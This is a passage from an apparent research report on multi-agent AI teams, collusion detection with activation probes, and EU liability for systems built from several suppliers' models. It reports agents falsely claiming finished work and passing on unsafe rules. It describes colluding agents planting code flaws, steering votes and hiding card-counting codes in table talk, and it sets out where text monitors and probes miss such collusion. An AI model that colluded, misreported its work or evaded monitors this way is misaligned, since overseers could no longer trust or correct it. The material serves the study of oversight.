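Srinivasan and colleagues studied short projects with a fixed end. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, left six agents running for two weeks with their own email accounts, files and long-term memory. Twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes to provoke failures. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another, so neither group mixed models.

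Several agents reported finishing work that they hadn't finished. One said it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only disabled its own access to the mailbox, and its owner could still see the email there. A false report like this matters more in a team because the next agent may rely on it without checking.

Agents passed on both bad and good habits. One adopted a set of unsafe rules and shared them with another agent without being asked. In the other group, an agent that had refused a suspicious request learned that its partner had complied with a similar one. It warned the partner, which then said it would stop complying, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. On another occasion, the same two agents congratulated each other for confirming their owner's identity, although both had relied on the same account and neither had checked it independently. These are individual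 cases, and Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure how often they occur.

Teams can also do badly because their agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings, including a fully booked clinic and a shared computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, while the team achieved 30%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

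### What changes when the models differ

The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* had equally capable members, and some still neglected the most important check. Giving every role an equally strong model is therefore not enough to prevent this failure. The safety lead and the document might also help a mixed team, because they change the agents' responsibilities rather than their capabilities. But the study can't show whether weaker coders would neglect more checks, or whether a stronger manager would make up for them.

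Other experiments from 2026 did vary capability within a team, though most measured only performance. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) combined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, listed here from strongest to weakest. The teams could run a program but not read its code, and had to recreate it. A lead agent divided up the work, and each worker received only its own part.

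In teams whose workers were all Luna, replacing a Luna lead with Terra raised the team's score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. The team with a Terra lead still scored 10.3% below a single Sol agent, so having more agents didn't make up for using weaker models.

The value of cheap workers depended on their job. When Luna workers explored the program and reported to a Sol lead before it wrote any code, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain over a single Sol agent, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. When they checked the lead's code, the score hardly changed, so adding a cheap checker doesn't guarantee a better product. The Luna checkers may have missed the mistakes that mattered, or Sol may already have found most of what they could find. Samway and colleagues note that they didn't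 evaluate safety.

Two smaller comparisons also favour a strong model in charge. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 combinations of model sizes in a building-management system and found that, on a limited budget, the most capable model was most useful as the orchestrator. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), a team whose weak chair passed work to a strong member needed 46.8 model calls, compared with 22.6 for the strong member alone. But in *MECoBench* (2026), where agents act in simulated physical surroundings, a team with a strong leader and weak workers completed nearly as many parts of its tasks as an all-strong team but far fewer whole tasks. Kim and colleagues had also found strong workers more valuable than a strong planner on web browsing, so the best role for the strong model still seems to depend on the task.

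Initial evidence from one survival game suggests that mixing models may also make coordination harder. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested six mixed teams of three models in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. They compared each team's results with the average for its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams earned less of the reward for coordinated actions, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although most did slightly better on the rest of the game. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have different planning and communication habits.

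### Should the safety lead be the strongest model?

A safety lead has to take responsibility for problems outside its own task and repair other agents' work. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, measured abilities close to both. They put each of 19 models in a small team with the same teammates, which were older and generally weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and a scripted agent that created a problem. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so a failure was more likely to reflect how it worked with others.

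In one group of tests, the team needed something done that was no agent's job. Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with it in 72% of tests, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 5%. The five leading models averaged 73%, and the seven open-weight models 16%. A mixed team with cheap workers may therefore be more prone to neglected checks than the teams Srinivasan and colleagues studied. It would also depend more on having those checks explicitly assigned.

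In another group of tests, the model took over from a weaker one that had cheated or falsified a record. To pass, it had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. These results followed general ability much less closely:

| Model | Acted when nobody was responsible | Checked and repaired inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 64% |
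| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5% | 63% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small model, did better on inherited work than Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Opus. Each score comes from at most 30 tasks, so differences of several points may be due to chance. Still, a cheaper model that rarely takes on a check unprompted may do it quite well when the check is the lead's assigned job.

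The tests by Wu and colleagues also support naming a lead in larger teams. Models that resisted when one teammate pushed for an unsafe action approved more unsafe actions when several teammates pushed together. In larger teams, the models also left some work uninspected and so failed to report misconduct.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, the safety lead alone did little for Opus 4.1 teams but a great deal for Mythos Preview teams. This difference doesn't establish that a lead needs a strong model. The ordinary Opus 4.1 team was only 5 points behind its single agent, so the lead had little gap to close. Changing the model also changed the coders and the manager, so the effect of the lead's ability can't be separated from theirs.

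The strongest model is therefore a reasonable but unproven first choice for safety lead. The lead shouldn't automatically be the model that wrote the plan, since that model would be checking its own assumptions. The lead in the study was a coder, not the manager, and could change other agents' work. A weak lead without that permission could find a fault and still have to persuade a stronger agent to fix it.

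A firm could test whether its own system needs a strong model as safety lead by running four versions of the same team, pairing strong or weak coders with a strong or weak lead. It would keep the manager, instructions and budget the same, and plant a fault that appears only when the finished program runs. Suppose the teams with strong leads catch the fault in 18 of 20 runs, whichever coders they have, and those with weak leads catch it in 8. The firm should then spend its money on the lead. If the weak leads also catch it in 18 runs, naming a lead is enough, and the firm can use the stronger model elsewhere.

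## Reading several agents' internal activations to detect collusion

The teams in the previous tests neglected checks without agreeing to do so. Agents may also secretly agree to work against the people who deploy them, and their messages can look similar in both cases. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford's Witt Lab, therefore looks for collusion in the agents' activations instead of their messages. The method detects collusion almost perfectly in scenarios that resemble its training data, but less reliably in others. In the main tests, every agent in a group ran on the same model, so they don't show how well the method would work in a mixed-model system.

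### Why messages may not settle the question

In one of the paper's scenarios, a programmer submits code with a deliberate security flaw, and a colluding reviewer comments only on minor matters such as naming. An honest reviewer who missed the flaw could write the same comments. In another scenario, one stock analyst praises a company while a second points out risks in its competitors. Each argument is defensible by itself, but the analysts have secretly agreed to promote a stock in which they both have a stake.

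Colluding agents can leave little evidence in their public messages. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some members secretly tried to steer the vote towards the option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best text monitor they tested caught a quarter of all attempts. In the Hugging Face incident, however, colluding agents discussed their plans on a message board.

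### From activations to a verdict on the group

When an agent finishes a public message, the software records activations from five middle layers of the agent's model. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, each layer produces 5,120 numbers.

A probe turns these numbers into a score. Rose and colleagues trained it on groups in which they had instructed two of the four agents to collude. Training finds the direction, d, that best separates the colluders' activations from those of the honest agents. If z is an agent's activations, rescaled so that each number has the same average and spread, the agent's score is

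s = z · d.

Multiplying each number in z by its counterpart in d and adding up the results gives the agent's score. A higher score means the agent looks more like the colluders in the training data.

The last step combines the agents' scores into a verdict on the group. Rose and colleagues tried five rules, of which the simplest, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, measures how far the top two agents stand apart from the other two. If the scores in descending order are s₁ to s₄, it is

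S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2,

and the monitor flags the group when S passes a chosen threshold.

Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion is 2.1, and Deception Split is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. If the scores are instead 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, the peak is the same but the split falls to 1.2, because only one agent stands out. If an unfamiliar task raised all four scores by one point, the peak would rise by one point but the split would stay the same.

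Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that doesn't need to know the number. For a group of n agents, it compares every possible set of suspects, C, with everyone else:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|)),

where |C| is the number of suspects. The set with the highest value becomes the list of suspects. In the first example, the top two agents give 1.8, while the top agent alone and the top three each give about 1.3, so the rule names the top two.

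### Results on familiar and new scenarios

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test the method. Its Core set has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In a collusion run, two of the four agents have a private channel and secret instructions to steer the vote. In a control run, all four have honest instructions. Some agents told to collude refused or didn't follow through, so the researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

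The probes were trained only on the Core set. The Transfer set tests them on six other kinds of group work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. In the Stego set, the agents play blackjack, and one secretly tells a teammate when the remaining cards favor a high bet, using a code that each pair invents for itself and hides in ordinary table talk.

The paper reports results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Core committees from fields left out of the training data, the best rule scored 1.00 with all four models. On the other two sets, the results depended more on the model and the rule:

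| Model | Transfer, best rule | Transfer, Deception Split | Blackjack, best rule | Blackjack, Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

GPT-OSS-20B's Transfer scores cover only three kinds of work because the model produced no usable collusion in the others. The scores in the "best rule" columns are also somewhat inflated. The best rule varied, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results, whereas a firm would have to choose one in advance.

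A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. On Transfer with Llama, the best rule caught only 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-positive rate. This figure is rough because Transfer has only 36 control runs, so a 1% rate allows no false alarms.

### Comparison with monitors that read text

Rose and colleagues also had two language models read the blackjack table talk from 20 collusion games and 20 honest ones. They varied what they told these monitors beforehand:

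| What the monitor received | Qwen3-32B: caught | Qwen3-32B: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 5: caught | Claude Sonnet 5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A description of card counting | 3 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Examples from the Core committees | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

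The last row is the fairest comparison, because the probes had also learned only from Core committees, and they did much better than either text monitor. But Sonnet made no mistakes once it had a description and examples of the kind of collusion it had to detect. *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, an Oxford Engineering news article about the research, quotes Cullen saying that Sonnet flagged every game, but it did so only with the general instruction. An overseer who knows what kind of collusion to expect might therefore manage with a strong text monitor, while probes would be more useful against collusion that nobody had anticipated.

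### What a positive result proves

In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluder had secret instructions to collude and followed them, while no honest agent had any. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent acted on them. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions and kept them out of the prompt that all four agents shared, but they were still in the colluders' context.

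Mohsin and Rahman tested this with Qwen3-14B in the NARCBench committee scenarios by adding agents that received the same instructions as the colluders but refused. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing. When the researchers included refusers in the training data as innocent examples, the score rose to 1.00. But it fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed, so the new probe had also relied mostly on them. The score fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, when they repeated the test with two other models and a code-review task.

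The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. It flags any agent whose activations stray too far from the average for normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Flagging refusers matters less for the detector's original purpose of finding agents that an attacker has tampered with, since a refuser has also received a malicious instruction.

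Activations seem to contain some information about whether an agent has decided to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. With the instructions removed, this probe scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is too few for it to be the only safeguard.

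They also trained copies of the model to push for the worse option, so that no prompt needed to mention collusion. Their instruction-based probe separated these copies from honestly trained ones with a score of 0.995, but it may have detected some other effect of the training, not collusion. At the threshold set on the earlier data, it also wrongly flagged 21% of the honestly trained copies' runs.

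Collusion that nobody asked for is harder still to detect. Rose and colleagues ran a task in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway, and the researchers counted these rounds as collusion. Three of their five detection rules did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding. The researchers say the agents may have judged badly, in which case there was no secret plan for the probe to find.

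A positive result therefore shows that an agent's activations resemble those of agents that researchers had told to collude. It doesn't prove that the agent intended to collude or even went along with a plan. Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion requires communication and harmful actions but not intent. If a probe flagged two of the billing firm's agents, the firm should check their instructions and actions before concluding that they had conspired.

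### Groups that mix models

Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their four models, which a mixed-model system would also require. But they never combined scores from different models' probes within one group.

Activations from different models aren't directly comparable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that they lie in spaces with different dimensions and bases. A layer may have 5,120 numbers in one model and 2,880 in another, and the hundredth number in one needn't correspond to the hundredth in the other. Activation Alignment, one of Rose and colleagues' five rules, therefore can't be used when agents run on different models, because it averages the similarity between every pair of agents' activations.

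Rose and colleagues made one rough attempt to move a probe between models. They trained it on Qwen3-32B, cut that model's activations down to the size of GPT-OSS-120B's, and applied the probe to groups of agents running on GPT-OSS-120B. The five rules scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Only four agents in the experiment had done what the probe was meant to detect, and the researchers call the test exploratory. The test also doesn't show what would happen if both models were in the same group.

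Probe scores are easier to combine than activations, because each is a single number, but their scales may differ. Suppose two honest agents on model A score 0.2 and −0.2, and two on model B score 3.1 and 2.9. Deception Split is then 3.0, higher than in the earlier example with two suspicious agents, only because model B's scores are normally around 3. The firm could correct for this by measuring each agent against honest agents on the same model:

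adjusted score = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score of those honest agents and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much their scores vary. If σ is 1 for both models and μ is 0 for A and 3 for B, Deception Split falls to 0.3.

The same adjusted score can be stronger evidence of collusion for one model than for another. Suppose colluders average 3 on model A and 1 on model B, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 is about 90 times as likely to come from a colluder as from an honest agent on A, but only about 12 times as likely on B. To calculate these ratios, the firm would need examples of collusion from every model. Averaged over all five rules, Rose and colleagues' Transfer results ranged from 0.87 for Llama, the most capable model, to 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B. If that pattern holds more widely, the evidence would be weakest for a system's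 cheapest workers.

Differences between roles could also look like collusion. In a system with a planner and workers, honest agents have different jobs as well as different models. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) presents a method that needs no examples of collusion. It translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce, then looks for pairs of agents that share concepts the other agents lack. All the agents must run on the same model and have the same role. The method averaged 0.92 on Core but only 0.52 on Transfer, where agents have different roles and the method had only one observation of each. The billing firm would therefore need to compare its planner with honest planners, not with honest workers.

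Probes normally need retraining when a model changes, so training one for every model means repeating the work. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, studied ways to move probes between six models from four families using unlabelled text. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its angles to the activations that a shared set of example texts produces in the same model. Because every model processes the same examples, these coordinates have the same meaning across models. Tests of this approach included trivia and mathematics questions, but a probe for collusion would need to be tested separately.

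None of these methods helps with models whose activations the firm can't read. Because the billing firm rents its planner and checker, it could score only its worker. With one score, it couldn't compute Deception Split or tell whether the worker's and planner's scores differed from the rest of the group's. Rose and colleagues say that their method requires access to every agent's activations, and that suppliers of closed models could run probes on their own models. Each of the billing firm's two suppliers would have to send it their model's scores, along with the average and spread of scores for honest agents in the same role. Without the average and spread, the firm couldn't tell whether a score of 2.1 was suspicious or ordinary.

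## Legal and organisational responsibility when components come from different suppliers

Under the EU's new product liability rules, a person injured by a defective mixed-model system can claim full compensation from the firm that assembled it, without finding out which model failed. It matters which model failed when the firm later tries to recover money from its suppliers, and the records that could show this may be on another company's servers.

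Suppose a firm sells an app that controls household hot-water systems. It rents the planner from one company and the monitor from another, and runs an open-weight worker on its own machines. A customer asks for hotter showers. The planner wrongly concludes that the boiler has its own temperature limit and tells the worker to remove the app's limit as redundant. The worker does so. The monitor reads only the worker's transcript and approves the change because it matches the instruction. The next day, water at 70°C scalds the customer.

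### Who is liable to the customer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software as well as physical goods. According to its explanatory recitals, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The customer must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

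The firm is a manufacturer because it developed the app, and it is liable for defects in the components it integrated. Showing that each model works well on its own wouldn't help the firm avoid liability, because the app as a whole has to be safe.

The two suppliers may also be liable, because the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective. Liability is then joint and several, so the customer can demand the full amount from any of the liable companies. If a supplier is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

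It is less clear whether the planner is defective. All language models make mistakes, and the supplier could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be right about every boiler. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer is liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts haven't yet had a chance to decide how that applies to a rented model.

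The monitor's supplier faces a stricter test in one respect. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. Publishing a miss rate wouldn't be enough to protect the supplier, since warnings can't make a defective product safe. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the product containing the component. The supplier could argue this here, because the firm chose to show the monitor only the worker's transcript, which contained no sign of the planner's mistake.

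The developer of the worker model may not be liable under the Directive, which excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into its product is liable for it instead. Not every open-weight model qualifies for the exclusion, because some licences restrict use, and a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services might be acting commercially.

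The Directive also compensates individuals only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It excludes pure economic loss, so a customer the billing firm overcharged would have to rely on other law, such as contract law.

### When the rules apply and what countries can change

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new. If the firm launched its app in November 2026 and later replaced the planner, the new rules could apply, provided the change increased the risk and altered the app's performance in a way the firm hadn't foreseen.

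EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The customer would sue under that national law, because a directive binds governments rather than companies. In a country that missed the deadline, the customer might have to rely partly on the old rules.

Countries generally can't make the protection stronger or weaker, but national law still determines how courts calculate compensation, whether they award money for pain and suffering, and how companies split the payment. A company normally isn't liable if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but countries can limit this defence. It would be hard to prove in the hot-water case because researchers have already published evidence that monitors miss what they can't read.

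### How the customer can prove a defect

A customer can't be expected to trace an error through three models. Once the customer shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the firm to present that evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from its logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

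If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and a shower that runs scalding water is arguably an example. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its causal role, if the customer shows that it is likely. The European Union gives the example of a causal link that a customer could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

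A defendant can be required to disclose only the evidence it has. If the planner's supplier gives the firm only a summary of the planner's reasoning, the firm can hand over only that summary. The customer could also sue the supplier and ask for the full reasoning, but would first need a plausible claim against the supplier. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies that aren't parties to the case.

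### How the firm can recover money from its suppliers

Suppose the firm pays the customer €90,000. It can then seek contributions from any supplier that is also liable. If a court divided the loss equally among the firm, the planner's supplier and the monitor's supplier, the firm would recover €60,000. If the planner's supplier were bankrupt, the firm would probably bear some or all of that supplier's share.

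The firm may also have waived part of its claim. The Directive lets a small software company agree with a customer that the customer won't seek repayment from it for a defective component. If the firm made such an agreement with the monitor's supplier, it would recover only €30,000. No contract can reduce what the injured person receives.

The firm can't rely on the presumptions that helped the customer, because the Directive leaves claims between companies to national law. It may therefore have to show which component failed, and the best automated methods identify the right agent only about 70% of the time. Even identifying the right agent wouldn't establish liability, since a planner can cause an accident without being legally defective.

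### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates how companies build and use AI systems rather than how they compensate victims. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and many mixed-model systems wouldn't count as high-risk. The hot-water app might, if it served as a safety component of a gas boiler that needed an outside safety assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, the main duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider, the company that puts the whole system on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The provider needs a written agreement with its component suppliers on the information and technical access they will give it. Suppliers of free and open-source components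 are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose model. In practice, a firm that downloads a worker model may never have contact with its maker.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and to let people understand, override and stop them. It doesn't expressly require the log to contain each model's reasoning, so a system could meet the logging rule without recording why the planner treated the limit as redundant. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

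Under product liability law, the court presumes a product is defective if the law requires it to be able to keep logs and it can't. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the customer has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. Claims can generally start up to ten years after the product went on the market. A firm that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act but lose the evidence it would need against its suppliers.

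### Why readable logs can still hide what happened

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is a framework written for the Australian government on how organisations can keep such systems accountable in practice. It isn't law, and it offers a selection of controls rather than a required list.

The framework distinguishes systems by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may interact in an open environment with no common rules. If a vendor runs a model for a firm, the model counts as part of an agent that the vendor and the firm deploy jointly. The hot-water system therefore belongs to the first group, even though it has three suppliers.

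The example has several of the risk factors for that group. The planner passes its instruction in ordinary language, without a required field for evidence that the boiler has a limit. No component checks the result against what the customer wanted, a hotter but still safe shower. The information needed to explain the accident is spread across three models' contexts.

Because of that last factor, a reviewer can understand every log and still not understand what the system as a whole did. As with the billing firm's deleted discount check, the worker's and the monitor's logs each look correct, and a reviewer can find the mistake only by also reading the planner's record.

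Reid and colleagues describe a real case in which a false belief spread between agents. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file named as if it were the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Someone who read only one of the later agents' logs might have thought the agent was sensibly looking for a missing document.

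The framework suggests giving reviewers a map of how information moved between agents and a standard summary of each handoff. It also recommends that the organisation test how accurately and quickly reviewers can reconstruct a finished job from the logs. The hot-water firm could do most of this itself, but a map wouldn't recover reasoning that the planner's supplier withholds. The framework treats such opacity mainly as a problem between separately governed agents, which understates how early it can arise.

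Some failures have no single cause but result from many individually reasonable actions, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. Better records can't identify a decisive step in these cases, so Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people or roles will be accountable. The Directive similarly makes the manufacturer liable for the whole product.

### Controls at the boundary between organisations

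Now suppose the boiler's maker runs its own service agent. The planner asks whether the boiler has a temperature limit. The service agent says yes, meaning a setting the user can change, but the planner takes it to mean a fixed safety cut-off. Having two organisations govern separate agents adds new risk factors: the same word can mean different things to each side, neither can inspect the other's agent, and neither can undo an action once the other has relied on it.

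The framework's controls for this situation would help in different ways:

| Control | Effect in the hot-water case |
|---|---|
| Agreed definitions of important terms | "Limit" means a fixed cut-off to both agents |
| Agents restate the terms before acting | The misunderstanding may surface before the change |
| Human review and a waiting period | A technician has time to stop the change |
| Verifiable identities for agents | The log shows which company answers for each message |
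| A shared log with signed records | Neither company can quietly rewrite its account |
| Joint testing | The companies can find the fault before customers do |

A signature shows that a company vouches for a record, but doesn't prove that the record is true. The controls also need the other company's cooperation, so the firm would have to negotiate them before connecting the agents. Checking permissions once isn't enough. In another of the framework's examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its permissions only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

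### Can responsibility always be fully assigned?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that full accountability becomes mathematically impossible when AI agents are autonomous enough and interact with people in a loop. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and impose four conditions:

- Only those who helped cause the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
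- At least one share must be larger than some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The argument measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what a human supervisor would approve. The other is how much of what it believes the supervisor can't infer. Λ is the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop. According to the paper, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most

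n × (1 − Λ).

This is less than 100% whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, so part of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The hot-water system as described has no such loop. Suppose the firm adds a technician who reads the monitor's reports and adjusts the planner's instructions. The loop then has four members, and the threshold is 0.75. If both numbers are 0.9 for every model, Λ is 0.81. Each member's share can be at most 19%, which leaves at least 24% unassigned.

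The proof depends on three main assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be, at least approximately, a mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent chooses independently. Anyone who can affect an outcome must be able to foresee it to some degree, and vice versa. The loop must also settle into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent.

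The paper's argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is hard to accept. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing that there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. The condition caps the driver's responsibility at 5%, leaving 95% unassigned even though no AI was involved. The paper claims that responsibility can always be fully assigned below its threshold, but to show this it assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%, which is not true in the driver's case.

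The proof also has a gap above the threshold. Its conclusion that people can't foresee the outcome with high probability rests on the premise that they know little about what an autonomous agent will do. That premise isn't enough when the outcome is common. If the app had removed a necessary limit in 19 of 20 tests, the firm could expect it to do so again without knowing anything about the planner's reasoning that day.

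The claim that transparency can't solve the problem applies only while autonomy stays fixed, but transparency lowers autonomy as the paper defines it. If the technician could read the planner's reasoning and the planner's second number fell from 0.9 to 0.6, Λ would be 0.54 and the gap would disappear.

The paper identifies a real conflict between limiting blame to what people could foresee and assigning all of it. Compensation law can avoid this conflict by dropping the first requirement. The Directive makes the firm liable regardless of how precisely it could have predicted the scalding, and several companies can each owe the full compensation. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility, and find that the impossibility no longer holds if a group can be responsible for what its members caused together.

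### Should the deployer or the supplier bear the loss?

The strongest reason to hold the deployer responsible is that it chose the combination. The hot-water firm decided that the monitor would read only the worker's transcript, and only the firm could have tested the three models together on real boilers. It also kept whatever it saved by using a cheap worker. A planner's supplier may have thousands of customers and can't examine every system they build. If it had to pay for all their design mistakes, it would probably raise prices or forbid risky uses for everyone, including customers who design their systems carefully.

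But the supplier knows things the deployer can't find out. It has the planner's full reasoning, knows how the model was trained, and may have seen the same mistake in other customers' systems. It can also correct the model for every customer at once, or change it without the deployer noticing. If deployers always paid for the damage, suppliers would have less reason to fix such faults or share what they know. A small deployer could also go bankrupt over a fault it couldn't have discovered.

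The Directive's rule is sensible for the customer, who can claim from either the deployer or the supplier if both are liable. Between the two companies, the deployer should probably bear the loss when the components worked as described but the combination was unsafe. The supplier should bear it when the component fell short of its description, or when the supplier knew of a relevant fault and did not disclose it.

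That division works only if the companies can find out which of these happened. The hot-water firm could ask for contracts that require the planner's supplier to keep its full reasoning for ten years, give notice before changing the model, and release the records to an independent expert after an accident. The contract could also presume that the planner was at fault if the supplier failed to produce them, as a court does for an injured customer. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company. If so, it should count the missing records against the planner when deciding whether to buy it.
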